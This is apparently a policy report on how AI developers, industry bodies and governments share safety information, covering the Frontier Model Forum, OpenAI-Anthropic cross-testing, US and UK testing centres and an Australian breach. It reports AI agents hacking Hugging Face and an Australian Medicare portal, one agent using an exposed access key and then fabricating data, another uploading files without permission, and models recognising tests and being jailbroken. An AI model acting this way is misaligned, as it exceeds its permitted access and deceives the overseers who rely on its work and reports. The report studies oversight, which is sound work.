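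The safeguard's training method is the hardest thing to decide whether to share. If it only teaches an agent to stop at a boundary, a rival that uses it will cause fewer accidents, including ones that harm the holder. If it works by making the agent follow long instructions more reliably, the rival also gets a better agent. In *Trump-Xi Summit in Beijing Should Make Shared AI Risks a Priority*, MacCarthy and Schonander (2026) call for the United States to develop shared control practices with China. They cite a risk evaluation which found that Kimi K2.5, a Chinese model, refused requests for bioweapons help less reliably than American models did. Its developer has released the model openly, so its weak refusals are a problem for Americans too. This is a good argument for sharing a method of training refusals, but a much weaker one for sharing a method that makes agents more dependable in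 general.

A developer that has the method could usually share it with a competitor in the same country, because it would lose some commercial advantage but its country would lose nothing to a rival country. The developer would still have to withhold anything that might help users get around the safeguard.

Advisory arrangements should not give anyone a model's weights, because whoever has them has the model's capability and can remove its safeguards by further training. However, keeping the weights secret may only delay rivals. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026), which came out of a conference of researchers, companies and officials in Singapore that May, puts openly available models 3 to 12 months behind the best closed ones. A rival may therefore soon have a similar model anyway, which makes sharing safeguards more urgent and some of the secrecy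 around them less valuable.

### Sharing less than the whole

A developer or government that won't share a piece of safety knowledge in full can often share part of it, but any form of partial sharing makes it harder for the recipient to check what it is told.

The simplest approach is to share results without methods. A developer might report that its agent escaped in two of 100 attempts, without disclosing the test. The recipient then can't tell whether the environments were hard to escape or whether the testers tried to draw out the agent's full abilities. The agent may also have behaved well because it recognised the test. The Singapore report describes models' ability to recognise tests as a major practical challenge. Even bare results are scarce in China, where only five of the 10 leading developers published safety test results with any release over the past year, according to figures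 from the research group Concordia AI reported by The Korea Times.

A summary can cover the methods too, but the holder decides what to leave out. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025) quotes one developer's policy for models that pose a serious risk to public safety. The developer "may" give governments a description of the model, the test results and its plans for reducing the danger, subject to confidentiality. The assessors found this language vague. A recipient can check a summary of an accident against other accounts, such as one from the company whose server the agent attacked, but it has no second source for a test run entirely inside the developer's building.

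Testing on the holder's premises lets the recipient check the model for itself. The recipient puts its own questions to the model on machines the holder controls, so the holder keeps the weights. In 2025 OpenAI and Anthropic did something similar remotely when each ran its own internal tests on the other's public models, according to *Enabling Frontier Lab Coordination to Mitigate AI Safety Risks* (2025). The recipient still has to trust that the model it tests is the one the holder will release. It may also have to show the holder its questions, which the holder could then train on. Bucknall and colleagues mention early demonstrations of secure computing environments that keep the test data private.

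Even supervised testing may reveal too much to a rival. The Associated Press reported that the US government accuses China of "aggressive, malicious" efforts to extract capabilities from American models, a charge China rejects. A company can extract capabilities without access to a model's weights by collecting the model's answers and training its own model on them. The model's holder can guard against this by limiting how many questions visitors ask, but finding rare failures takes many questions.

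Verification research might eventually avoid some of these trade-offs. Bucknall and colleagues describe audits that would let an outsider confirm a reported result, using mathematical proofs that reveal nothing else about the model. The outsider could then trust that this model escaped in two of 100 attempts. It would still not know whether the test was any good, and an accurate result from an easy test would reveal little about the model.

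### Where later work disagrees

Nobody seems to have tested the 2025 ratings directly, but some researchers have set different priorities. *Frontier AI Safety and Governance 2026* (2026) recommends that international cooperation begin with coordinated model evaluations, because governments need risk evidence that they can compare and review. Bucknall and colleagues consider such evaluations one of the harder areas for cooperation.

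Bucknall and colleagues distinguish collaboration, in which partners work on something together, from coordination, in which they agree on a goal and pursue it separately. Two countries could coordinate by testing their own models for the same dangers and reporting the results in the same form. They would need a common protocol, but neither would have to see the other's questions or models. The results would be comparable, although each side would have to trust the other to report them accurately.

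The Singapore report is more favourable to the framework. It cites the 2025 paper for the view that research on managing AI's risks is often in everyone's interest, at least when it doesn't involve sensitive intellectual property. Elsewhere it goes further, claiming that the parties can often agree on research priorities and share much of what researchers learn with little or no competitive disadvantage. More than 100 people from 13 countries contributed, including employees of OpenAI, Anthropic, Alibaba and Huawei, so this view has support among the firms that would bear any disadvantage. But Bucknall and several of his co-authors also contributed, so the report isn't an independent check on their work.

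Governments have so far acted much as the framework would suggest. In September 2026 the United States proposed a system for notifying China of AI incidents that threaten national security. *Despite trust deficit, US and China explore alert system for AI safety* (Lim and Kok, 2026) reports that experts saw room for agreed ways of communicating in a crisis. Such a protocol doesn't require either side to test the other's models. But it was also the least demanding option available to the two governments, so they might have chosen it even if they weren't worried about leaking capability.

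A developer could test the ratings more directly by giving a protocol or a safeguard's training method to one of two similar research teams, having each team try to improve a copy of the same model, and comparing the models' general abilities after a few months. If the team with the extra material did no better, the developer would have a much stronger reason to share it with a rival.

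## What do competing AI developers tell one another about safety?

Since March 2025 some of the largest AI developers have had a private channel for warning one another about flaws in their models, attacks on them and dangerous abilities. OpenAI and Anthropic have also tested each other's released models. Both arrangements are voluntary, and their published terms don't require a company to tell its rivals about an accident. American nuclear power companies accepted much closer scrutiny from one another after 1979, although they too kept control of their own plants.

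### The nuclear operators' institute

In March 1979 a reactor at Three Mile Island in Pennsylvania partly melted down after a fairly minor cooling fault. Investigators blamed poor emergency training and badly designed instruments and alarms. Public support for nuclear power fell from 69% in 1977 to 46% after the accident, according to Live Science's *AI giants are one big mistake away from catastrophe*. The accident hurt every nuclear power company, though only one had run the plant. That December the industry founded the Institute of Nuclear Power Operations (INPO).

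INPO's members help write standards for running a plant well and commit to meeting them. Teams that include experienced operators visit each plant and judge it against those standards. A presentation published by CSIS, a Washington research institute, describes the reviews as "intrusive" and "comprehensive". INPO briefs the company's chief executive on its concerns and asks for action. Chief executives and other senior managers also sit on INPO's board.

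The reviews stay private, so a company can be frank with the inspectors without publicizing its failings. But its chief executive still has to face the heads of other companies, who could suffer for its mistakes. Michael Morris, chairman of a company that owned a nuclear plant, told Claims Journal (2010) that chief executives' involvement was "the key to the success of INPO".

*Nuclear Regulation* (1991), a report by Congress's audit office, the GAO, found that INPO has no legal authority over the companies. According to the NRC, the federal nuclear regulator, the industry itself gave INPO enough authority to press individual members to change. Insurance may add to the pressure. Devanney, a blogger and harsh critic of the NRC, argues that American law makes the plants insure one another against a major accident, and that a plant outside INPO would find it nearly impossible to get insurance.

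The NRC inspects the same plants and can fine them or shut them down, so a company that ignores INPO's private advice may later have to answer to the NRC. One danger of this arrangement is that the NRC could rely on INPO's evaluations and warnings instead of producing its own, which would leave the public with less information because INPO's reports are confidential. Congress had asked the audit office whether this was happening.

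A year after the accident, American reactors were running about 60% of the time. In the three years before 2010, the figure was above 90%, according to Claims Journal. E&E News' *A critical moment for the nuclear safety policeman* describes 1998 modelling from the Massachusetts Institute of Technology that attributed fewer unexpected shutdowns and more time at full output to INPO. The article also quotes an estimate that recovering from even a simple emergency shutdown costs roughly $10 million, so the companies had a financial reason to take INPO's advice.

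It is unclear how much INPO contributed to the rise in running time, because the NRC was supervising the plants throughout. Running time also measures reliability more directly than safety, and much of the praise for INPO comes from people in the industry. Some developers of new reactors aren't convinced they need this much cooperation.

James Ellis, a retired admiral who once led INPO, listed several reasons why other industries might struggle to copy it. A single accident had changed the whole nuclear industry. Its companies mostly served different regions, ran nearly identical technology and had no trade secrets to protect from each other. An AI developer risks losing business by admitting a weakness to a competitor, a risk that a power company in Michigan didn't face when it admitted one to a power company in Georgia.

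### The Frontier Model Forum

The nearest thing AI developers have to INPO is the Frontier Model Forum, an industry-supported non-profit whose members include Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and OpenAI. It works on good practice and safety research, and it helps companies, governments and researchers share information. In March 2025 its member firms signed an agreement to exchange three kinds of information, which the Forum sets out in *FMF Information Sharing*.

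Vulnerabilities are flaws that make a model less safe or secure. They include jailbreaks, which are inputs that get around a model's safeguards, and data poisoning, in which someone plants harmful material in the data a model learns from. Threats are attempts to break into or manipulate a model. For example, a member might describe a group of hackers and its methods. Capabilities of concern are abilities that could cause large-scale harm, such as helping to make biological weapons, attacking computer networks or acting without human direction.

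Warnings about vulnerabilities and threats, like incident reports, do little to help rivals build more capable models. Information about capabilities of concern is more sensitive, because a company that warns its rivals that its next model can find unknown software flaws also tells them how far ahead it is.

In February 2026 the Frontier Model Forum's *Progress Update* reported that members had shared information of all three kinds, including security vulnerabilities, collections of jailbreaks and improved safety protocols. The Forum had also used the agreement to produce guidance and test data for prompts that have both harmless and dangerous uses in biology and cybersecurity. It keeps the exchanges confidential and says its procedures protect members' intellectual property and comply with competition law.

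The update doesn't give the number of warnings or an example of a flaw that one company fixed because another had reported it. Keeping the details secret is reasonable, since a published jailbreak would help attackers. But a yearly count of warnings and the repairs they led to would reveal very little, and it would let outsiders judge whether the channel matters. People outside the nuclear industry could at least see how often reactors ran, even though they couldn't read INPO's reviews.

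The Forum's director, Chris Meserole, has argued for more openness about what the companies learn. He wrote in testimony for a congressional hearing that he joined because the public and policymakers would need trusted channels for information about frontier models and their risks (Meserole, 2026). The Forum publishes some material but uses the private channel for more sensitive warnings. It plans to let other frontier developers try the exchange, which would help companies that now have to discover the same attacks on their own.

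In a May brief, the Frontier Model Forum (2026) distinguished voluntary sharing from incident reporting and called for clearer frameworks and protections to encourage companies to share. It also suggested learning from cybersecurity, where firms have more experience exchanging information about attackers. Its members seem to think current protections are too weak for them to share at least some of what they know. This is plausible, though companies asking for legal protection may also want to limit their liability for accidents.

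The biggest difference from INPO is that the Forum doesn't inspect developers. Members learn of a problem through the Forum only if another member has noticed it and decided to report it.

### OpenAI and Anthropic test each other's models

In the summer of 2025, OpenAI and Anthropic each ran their own safety tests on the other's publicly available models, and both published the results that August. They tested the models through an application programming interface (API), the connection paying customers use to send requests to a model. Each company relaxed some of the outer filters that would have blocked the test questions, so the testers could see more of a model's behaviour than an ordinary customer could, but they never had its weights.

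Each company reported weaknesses in the other's models. Anthropic found that two OpenAI models, GPT-4o and GPT-4.1, were much more willing than its own to help with simulated misuse, including bioweapons development. It judged that OpenAI's o3, a model trained to reason at length before answering, behaved about as well as its own models or better. OpenAI found that Claude Opus 4 and Claude Sonnet 4 refused to answer up to 70% of the questions in one test of factual accuracy. OpenAI's reasoning models refused far less often but gave more wrong answers.

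These results were useful because each company ran tests that the other had not designed its models around. They also showed that a company would publish findings favourable to a competitor. But the two companies used different tests that reflected their own ideas of safety, so the results are not a ranking. All the models were also on sale by then, so any dangerous weakness had already reached the public.

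The two companies later discussed a legally binding agreement to do this again, and in September 2026 The Information's *OpenAI and Anthropic Neared Deal to Stress-Test Each Other’s AI* reported that they had come close to one. SBS's Korean report, *오픈AI-앤트로픽, '서로 AI 모델 검증' 협약 추진*, said lawyers had been finalising the terms early in the year. Each company would have had API access to the other's commercial models and would not have kept the other's data. A person familiar with the talks said it was unclear whether the companies had concluded the deal before unreleased OpenAI models hacked other companies that summer. Both companies declined to comment. Mint's *OpenAI, Anthropic negotiate landmark deal to stress-test each other’s AI models* described the talks as ongoing.

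The draft left out unreleased models, as *报道：OpenAI和Anthropic正在洽谈相互进行压力测试*, 华尔街见闻's Chinese summary of the report, pointed out. In July 2026, unreleased OpenAI agents spent four days hacking Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, along with other companies and OpenAI's own systems. Under the draft, Anthropic's testers would never have seen those agents, so they could not have caught the problem.

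Elon Musk, whose company SpaceX also develops AI, proposed in September that rival developers review each other's models before release. Developers would then learn more about the safety of one another's models, but a competitor would also get an early look at a product and its weaknesses, which it might use in its own sales pitch. OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, preferred a proposal by Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, to have independent evaluators work inside each company. Independent evaluators have less reason to misuse what they learn, but rivals have already built comparable systems and may know better where to look for problems.

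### A standards body without a government

In July 2026 Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind proposed an American-led body that would test frontier models before release and could slow the industry down if necessary (Constantin, 2026, *Hassabis wants a FINRA-style referee for frontier AI*). He wanted companies to provide most of its funding because it would need expert staff and a lot of computing power. In August he stopped running Google's AI work. He remains DeepMind's chair and plans to spend more time on policy (The National, 2026, *King Charles leads push against 'misuse' of AI technology*).

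OpenAI confirmed on 15 September that it was working with Anthropic and Google on the idea of an AI standards body, according to The Straits Times' *OpenAI, Anthropic and Google are working to create an AI standards body* (2026). The companies had begun talking before Amodei published an essay on 12 September calling for slower AI development, The Information's *Anthropic, OpenAI, Google Quietly Discussed an AI Safety Standards Body* reported.

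Google, OpenAI and Anthropic plan to create a body tentatively named the Standards Authority for Frontier AI. *Google, OpenAI, Anthropic plan a Standards Authority for Frontier AI* (Stan, 2026) relays reports that the body would set standards for testing models before release and for reporting safety incidents, and would certify outside auditors. The three companies originally wanted federal oversight, but decided to go ahead without it when a draft executive order failed to win enough support inside the Trump administration.

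The companies hoped to launch the authority by the end of 2026 or early in 2027, and no reliable report of a launch had appeared by 4 December. They had considered several well-known people for chief executive but had not announced a choice. They had also not explained what the authority could do to a member that released a model without testing it.

Their model is the Financial Industry Regulatory Authority (FINRA), a private body that supervises American brokerage firms and can fine, suspend or expel them. Federal law requires nearly all brokers who deal with the public to belong to such a body, so expulsion usually puts a firm out of business. The Securities and Exchange Commission, a federal agency, supervises FINRA and can review its penalties.

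| Body | Members | Main work | If a member breaks the rules |
|---|---|---|---|
| INPO | US nuclear plant operators | Inspects plants and reports privately | Pressure from other chief executives, and perhaps trouble getting insurance |
| Frontier Model Forum | AI developers | Passes on voluntary warnings | No published penalty |
| FINRA | US brokerage firms | Writes and enforces rules | Fines, suspension or expulsion |
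| Standards Authority (planned) | Google, OpenAI and Anthropic so far | Would set testing and reporting standards and certify auditors | Not yet settled |

Without a law behind it, the new authority would resemble INPO more than FINRA. A developer that disliked a penalty could leave and go on selling its models. INPO's members could leave too, but they would still have faced the NRC. AI developers have no federal regulator with comparable powers. The Council on Foreign Relations' *The U.S. Is About to Design an AI Regulator* argued in July that early design choices would decide whether a body modelled on FINRA could work. Removing federal oversight is probably the most important of those choices so far.

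The founders doubt that voluntary rules are enough. According to Ya Libnan's *AI leaders beg* (2026), Amodei wrote on 30 November that "the only way to ensure universal compliance is to mandate it in law". Portfolio's *Állami szabályozást és közös védőkorlátokat sürgetnek a vezető AI-cégek* (2026) explains that Amodei worries a single company could break a promise that all the others kept. The same day, OpenAI's founders called for common standards on superintelligence (AI far more capable than people), so that careful developers wouldn't fall behind careless ones.

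OpenAI's proposal included a common yardstick for capability, based partly on perplexity, a measure of how well a model predicts text. Developers would need something like this to agree on which models require extra safeguards. They would also have to share the measurements for unreleased models, information that OpenAI and Anthropic left out of their draft testing agreement.

Another problem is that Meta, Nvidia and SpaceX aren't among the companies planning the authority, although they have joined the three founders in a voluntary accord with the White House. CNA's *US administration officials met with signers of AI accord on Thursday* reports that all six agreed to hire an external auditor by 31 December 2026. They may therefore choose their auditors before the new authority has certified any, and Meta could point to the accord as a reason not to join the authority. If Meta didn't follow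 the authority's standard, one of the richest developers would be free to release models on its own terms.

### Does competition law get in the way?

American antitrust law bars competitors from making agreements that unreasonably restrict trade. Warning a competitor about a new jailbreak is unlikely to break this law, but agreeing to delay new models might, because customers would wait longer for better products and the companies would face less pressure from each other.

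In his September essay, Amodei asked the government for "a narrow waiver for certain kinds of safety conversations". Andrew Ferguson, who chairs the Federal Trade Commission (FTC), one of the two federal agencies that enforce antitrust law, responded a few days later. He said that companies that wanted both new regulations and an exemption were asking for "barriers to entry", and that "everyone should be deeply suspicious". The Indian Express' *US FTC chair suspicious of calls for AI antitrust exemptions* notes that he was giving a personal opinion and didn't name Anthropic.

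OpenAI's chief lobbyist, Chris Lehane, saw no need for the three companies to get a waiver to talk about safety. His position conflicts less with Amodei's than it seems to, because talking about safety and agreeing on a slower pace raise different legal questions. On talking about safety, several experts pointed to an earlier statement by the antitrust authorities that companies may share cybersecurity information. Much of what companies share through the Frontier Model Forum probably falls into that category.

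The U.S. Chamber of Commerce's *AI & Antitrust* (2026) asked antitrust experts whether companies that agree to slow the release of new capabilities need special protection from antitrust law. Most opposed an exemption, but many wanted guidance from the government. Some thought courts could already apply the "rule of reason", under which a judge asks whether an agreement's benefits for competition outweigh its harm. The Chamber is a business lobby and published only a selection of answers, so they should not be read as a survey of the profession.

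One respondent objected to relying on existing law because a slower release might make people safer without improving competition. The respondent cited a 1978 Supreme Court case about the National Society of Professional Engineers, which had banned its members from bidding against each other on price. The society argued that cheap engineering would produce unsafe buildings, but the court rejected that defence. A court could also reject a safety defence from AI developers who delayed their models together, even if the danger were real.

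Several experts suggested that companies ask the Justice Department for a business review letter. The companies would describe their plans, and the department would tell them whether it currently intended to challenge those plans. This is quicker than passing a law, and the department can change its position if companies misuse the permission. But the letter doesn't stop anyone else from suing. SBS reports that paying subscribers filed a class action on 20 September over the companies' support for coordinating the pace of AI. Only a statute could reliably protect developers against such suits, which is the best argument for the exemption that most of the experts opposed.

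Such a statute looks unlikely for now. Law360's *Trump Admin Calls AI Giants' Exemption Bid 'Moat-Digging'* reported that companies had approached Congress and federal regulators about a broad exemption that would allow a coordinated slowdown. As the headline indicates, the administration saw this as an attempt to keep competitors out.

Smaller developers have the same suspicion. Aidan Gomez, who runs the Canadian AI company Cohere, accused the leading American developers of forming a "cartel" in the name of safety. He accepts that AI needs guardrails but objects to a few companies writing them. Trump's adviser David Sacks raised a related objection to Amodei's proposed regulation, arguing that large developers can spread the cost of compliance over one family of models, whereas it could overwhelm companies that make many small, customised ones.

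Cohere competes with the companies it criticises, but Gomez may still be right. A testing standard written by three rich developers could easily require more computing power than a small company can afford. Safety advocates reply that small models can be dangerous too, particularly those that anyone can download and alter. The authority could partly solve the problem by giving smaller companies votes and requiring its most expensive tests only for the most capable models.

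The charge that these companies act as a cartel is weaker when they share warnings. If OpenAI tells Anthropic about an attack, a small developer loses only the benefit of hearing the warning too, and the Forum's plan to include other companies would address that.

### Will companies share what embarrasses them?

Legal permission would not give a company a reason to report its own mistakes. A developer that tells its rivals about a dangerous failure might lose customers, be sued or help a competitor recruit its staff. It can also expect the news to leak. The companies have so far been most open about discoveries that make them look capable or responsible.

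Anthropic disclosed on 30 November that unreleased Claude models had found a new way to attack the mathematics behind recent encryption standards. The attack needs an impractical amount of computing power, but it alarmed cryptographers enough that they set up an emergency review group. Within days, Anthropic, OpenAI, Google, Microsoft and five other companies jointly supported the American government's call for a quick move to encryption that also resists quantum computers. Anthropic's disclosure was responsible, and it also advertised how good its models were.

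Bad news about the companies themselves has sometimes come out through the press instead. Shortly before Thanksgiving, Axios reported that many employees at OpenAI and Anthropic thought their most powerful internal models could no longer be safely released. Amodei confirmed some of this in his November essay and added that Anthropic had pushed back its release schedule and delayed the start of training for its next model by six weeks. The companies may have told each other earlier through the Forum, but outsiders could not know.

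Still, developers do sometimes publish embarrassing incidents. OpenAI disclosed that one of its agents had used an exposed access key to search for historical data and, when the search failed, made the data up. Another had uploaded files to the internet without permission so that it could cite them in an answer. Rivals who train similar agents can learn a good deal from these accounts. But OpenAI chose which incidents to describe and when, so its rivals can't tell how common such incidents are.

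INPO avoided this problem by sending inspectors, who could find faults that a plant's managers had missed or chosen not to disclose. Independent evaluators inside AI companies could do something similar for the whole industry if their contracts let them warn other developers about what they find.

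## What do AI developers let governments and outside evaluators see?

Five American developers let a US government centre test their models before release, and OpenAI and Anthropic have promised to let outside evaluators work inside their companies. None of these testers can stop a release. A developer also decides for itself whether to tell a government that one of its models has done damage. In September 2026 OpenAI told Australia that one of its AI agents had broken into a government health website in June.

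### What the American centre receives

The US Commerce Department's testing centre began in 2023 as the AI Safety Institute. The Trump administration renamed it the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) in June 2025. By October 2026 it had become the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI), because President Trump prefers "super intelligence" to "artificial intelligence". Howard Lutnick, the commerce secretary, presented the first change as a break with regulation "used under the guise of national security". But the Tom's Hardware article *Google, Microsoft, and xAI agree to let US government test AI models* found that the centre's main job had stayed much the same. It tests whether models could help someone carry out a cyberattack or make a biological or chemical weapon.

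OpenAI and Anthropic have had agreements with CAISI, a centre within the standards agency NIST, since 2024. On 5 May 2026 the centre announced agreements with Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI, and said it had renegotiated the two older ones to fit the administration's AI policy. By then it had completed more than 40 evaluations, including some of unreleased models, according to NIST's *CAISI Signs Agreements Regarding Frontier AI National Security Testing*. The total seems to include tests of models already on sale, and NIST did not say how many of the evaluations led a developer to change something.

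Developers often give the centre versions of their models with the safeguards reduced or removed. This lets testers measure what a model is able to do, and therefore what an attacker could get by bypassing the safeguards. With an ordinary customer account, they would mostly learn how well the model refuses. The agreements allow testing in classified settings, and specialists from other parts of the government can take part. NIST's announcement doesn't mention access to model weights or how far ahead of a release testing must start.

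If the centre finds something alarming, it tells the developer, which can fix the problem, delay the model or release it anyway. NIST describes the purpose as "driving voluntary product improvements". No law lets the centre block a release, and in May it still had no permanent legal basis of its own. The government has other powers, such as the export controls it imposed on Anthropic's Mythos and Fable, but other officials use those powers and need not follow the centre's findings.

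That month the administration was considering a formal review of new models before release. Hatheway (2026) pointed out in *The White House Wants to Vet AI Models* that even this review would not necessarily have kept a model off the market.

The tests are also limited, especially for AI agents. Sayash Kapoor, a computer scientist who studies how to evaluate agents, told the Associated Press that there is still no standard way to test how safely they act in the real world. Older tests check only the result, such as whether an agent booked the right flight, so an agent can pass despite making a serious mistake along the way. An evaluator therefore needs a record of everything the agent did, as well as access to the model.

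### What the British institute's access produced

Britain's AI Security Institute (AISI) also relies on developers to volunteer their models and can't block a release. In 2024, it and the American centre jointly tested an upgraded version of Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet before it came out. They looked at its abilities in biology, hacking and software development, and how well its safeguards worked.

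Both institutes found that publicly known jailbreaks could routinely get around the protections built into the model. The weakness did not stop Anthropic from releasing the model in October 2024, and customers read about it only after the institutes published their results in November. But customers did get an assessment that Anthropic had not written. The institutes tested only the built-in protections, so the results don't show whether any other defences Anthropic used would have caught the same attacks.

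That model is long out of date, but the test shows the difference publication makes. If the institutes had reported only to Anthropic, the company would have learned just as much, but other developers, customers and governments would have had to rely on Anthropic's own account.

### Who does the American centre answer to?

The American centre has since lost much of its freedom to publish. In June 2026 White House officials, including National Cyber Director Sean Cairncross, told it to stop releasing its assessments while the government carried out a new executive order on AI. Hindustan Times reported that they also told it to take down the May announcement of its new agreements. The centre continued testing models and working with other agencies. In August members of Congress began asking why the public reports had stopped.

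The halt may not have covered everything. NIST's *Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI)* lists an assessment of GLM-5.2, a Chinese model that came out on 16 June, after the reported order. If the centre can publish findings about Chinese models but not American ones, its published work will make American models look safer by comparison than they are. One assessment is not enough to show that this is the policy.

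The centre's leadership has also been unstable. In April the White House removed its new director, Collin Burns, after four days. He had worked at Anthropic, which was then in a dispute with the Pentagon, and officials were reportedly worried about his ties to the company. The worry was understandable, since an adviser on AI safety should be independent of the firms it tests, but Burns had given up his Anthropic shares to take the job. His successor, Chris Fall, resigned after a few months, and the head of NIST has been running the centre as well.

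In October CNA relayed a report that the three senior officials due to move to the White House would answer to Cairncross and Michael Kratsios, the president's science adviser. About six months earlier, Lutnick had invited both men to help manage the centre. A White House official said that coordination with the Commerce Department had been poor and that the centre's leaders needed to be closer to where decisions were made.

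Then in November the Associated Press, citing two anonymous former officials, reported that the White House had asked staff at the centre to report informally to one of its offices. The account doesn't name the office, and the White House did not answer specific questions about it.

Critics fear that officials could soften or bury findings that hurt the technology industry. Others think the centre might gain influence and money by being closer to the president. Both could happen. The centre's earlier evaluations had little effect on the fight over Mythos and Fable. Officials who meet the president's advisers every week would be harder to ignore, but they would also have more reason to tell those advisers what they want to hear.

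The British case suggests that an adviser can work closely with a government's leaders and remain useful. AISI has close links to the prime minister's office and still publishes much of its work, so outsiders can compare its findings with what ministers do. The American centre has moved closer to the White House while publishing less. If it warned against a release and the White House ignored the warning, the public might never know. An informal reporting line makes this worse because it leaves nobody clearly responsible for changing or withholding a finding.

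The centre also has duties that conflict with its independence. NIST lists representing American interests abroad among the centre's tasks, including guarding against "burdensome and unnecessary regulation of American technologies by foreign governments". This puts the centre in an awkward position when it finds something that would justify foreign rules on American AI companies.

### Evaluators inside the companies

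In his essay of 12 September, Dario Amodei committed Anthropic to accepting embedded evaluators, outsiders with lasting access similar to an employee's. Sam Altman promised that OpenAI would do the same. They could follow a model while the company trains it and uses it internally, whereas most government testing focuses on models that are about to be released or already on sale.

A test before release would not have covered the agent that broke into the Australian website, because it was running on an experimental model that OpenAI never intended to release. An evaluator with access to training records might have noticed the break-in, though OpenAI's own staff had those records and missed it for almost two months.

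Under the pledges, an embedded evaluator can advise against a training run or a release, but the company decides. The contract determines whether the evaluator may warn a government, another developer or the public. An evaluator who can report only to the company's management adds little protection for anyone else. When the Associated Press described the arrangements in November, Amodei and Altman were still promoting outside evaluation, but their companies could limit evaluators' access or stop using them.

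OpenAI and Anthropic give METR, a nonprofit that tests frontier models, access to models before release, and METR publishes its findings. It also receives computing credits from developers whose models it tests. Hatheway notes that organisations without such relationships often cannot get full access to models. METR could lose its access by being too critical, and that risk exists even if no company ever threatens to withdraw it. Hatheway proposes a network of research institutes with their own computers and with money from governments and charities. This would solve the funding problem, but the institutes would still need developers' permission to see an unreleased model unless the law required developers to give them access.

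The government can also use outside evaluation as an excuse to do less. Logan Koepke, of the civil rights group Upturn, asked what role government testing is meant to have if the largest companies are setting up their own systems and hiring their own evaluators. By November, the administration had not said how it would check that the six companies in the White House accord were keeping their promises.

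### The Medicare portal

In June 2026, OpenAI had an internal model without the usual safeguards researching public spending on medicines. The model tried and failed to get non-public data from one Australian health agency. It then found a way into another agency's website, the Medicare Statistics Reporting Service, which publishes figures about Australia's public health insurance, and took both public and non-public files.

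| Date in 2026 (Australian time) | What happened |
|---|---|
| 19 June | The agent breaks into the portal |
| By 12 August | OpenAI's security team records the incident |
| 10 September | OpenAI emails Services Australia, the agency that runs the portal |
| 11 September | The agency's staff see the email |
| 15 September | The agency confirms the flaw, tells the national signals intelligence agency and takes the portal offline |
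| 19 September | Ministers tell the prime minister's office, and Australia's AI Safety Institute learns of the incident |

The dates come from Information Age's *Inside OpenAI's Medicare breach*, based on almost 100 pages of messages that the government released to parliament. The prime minister, Anthony Albanese, announced the incident in late September and said OpenAI had taken "way too long". The government counts 84 days between the break-in and OpenAI's email to the agency, according to Tom's Hardware's *Australian PM says OpenAI took 84 days to email agency*.

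Roughly eight of those 12 weeks passed before OpenAI knew about the incident. It found it while reviewing billions of agent runs after its agents' July attack on Hugging Face, then did not tell the agency for at least four more weeks. A legal reporting deadline could shorten only this second delay. To shorten the first, a company has to monitor its agents closely enough to catch a break-in when it happens.

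OpenAI eventually sent its warning to a public email address for reporting security flaws. Staff checked that inbox once a day and often found hoaxes in it. The email described a "security vulnerability", and the agency at first rated the incident as low in impact. The two sides seem to have had no agreed contact for an AI accident, so a warning that should have gone to senior officials went into a queue. Katy Gallagher, the responsible minister, accepted that the government could have handled the inbox better.

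The email's contents may have been a bigger problem than its timing. OpenAI wrote on 10 September that it had found no evidence that the model had accessed credentials, such as passwords or access keys. The minister's first briefing, eight days later, repeated this claim because her officials had not yet finished checking the logs themselves. OpenAI's *How we will do better for Australia* (2026), the apology it published on 28 September, gave a fuller account. IT-Online's *OpenAI promises to do better after Australian breaches* (2026) reports that the company now said the model had run commands on the service and retrieved internal files, credentials and statistics. OpenAI may have learned more in the meantime.

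Three other Australian bodies were affected to different degrees. In Victoria, for example, agents used an exposed access key to query a state health reporting system. OpenAI said no individual medical or crime records were accessed in any of the four cases.

On 16 September OpenAI published a framework for reporting misbehaviour by its models, together with six incidents. The Medicare break-in was not among them, although OpenAI had known about it for a month. The framework puts cases that affect another organisation on a "Slow Track" for security reasons. There is a sensible argument for delaying publication, because disclosing a flaw before the victim has fixed it would help other attackers, but this does not justify a delay in telling the victim.

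The Australian government was not eager for publicity either. On 18 September the agency's head of cybersecurity said he would ask OpenAI not to publish anything about the break-in unless both sides agreed. If both had preferred silence, the public could have waited even longer to learn about it.

In OpenAI's favour, it looked for past incidents and reported this one, which the agency had apparently not detected. A company that wanted to hide the break-in could probably have done so. Altman acknowledged that OpenAI's procedures "were not up to scratch here". OpenAI's voluntary disclosure informed Australia of the break-in, but it came late, went through the wrong channel and got an important detail wrong.

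### Australia's response

The government ordered a rapid review, led by the prime minister's department. On 10 November it released the review's 18 recommendations and accepted all of them. They include considering whether to require reports, with deadlines, when an AI system misbehaves or breaks into a computer network. The review also suggested considering changes to criminal law for serious misconduct.

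The same day, ministers announced that they would make safety rules compulsory for every frontier AI company that wants to operate in Australia. Piper Alderman's *Mandatory AI Safety And Security Protections For Frontier AI* (2026), a law firm's summary, lists six proposed duties:

- keep security controls in place throughout development and use
- identify and manage serious risks
- allow independent evaluation of models
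- notify the government of incidents rapidly
- publish a safety and security framework
- adapt as standards change

A new regulator would enforce these duties and could impose "significant penalties", with Australia's AI Safety Institute providing technical advice. Leaving enforcement to the regulator may help the institute keep developers' cooperation, though companies will be more careful about what they tell an adviser that works alongside a regulator.

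The government plans to introduce the bill in 2027, according to Reuters' *Australia to mandate AI breach reporting, create regulator after OpenAI breach*. Ministers have not yet defined a frontier company or a reportable incident, or said how soon "rapidly" means. A rule that required reports only of stolen personal data would not have covered the Medicare case, since nobody has found that the agent took any.

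A parliamentary committee that studied similar questions published its final report at the end of November. It wants evaluators to have "employee-like access" to a developer's systems, which sounds much like what Anthropic and OpenAI have offered, but a developer's contract would no longer decide whom the evaluators answer to. In its early advice in October, the committee recommended requiring them to report risks and incidents to the government, according to UA.News' *Australian committee recommends oversight of AI companies*.

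The committee also recommended what Piper Alderman's *Australia's AI Inquiry* (2026) describes as limited-use protections for the information companies report. Regulators could not base a penalty on the report itself, but they could investigate separately and punish what they found. These protections serve a purpose similar to the secrecy of the nuclear industry's peer reviews, because a company that expects a fine for each incident it reports will define incidents narrowly. The government has agreed to explore such protections but did not promise them in its November announcement.

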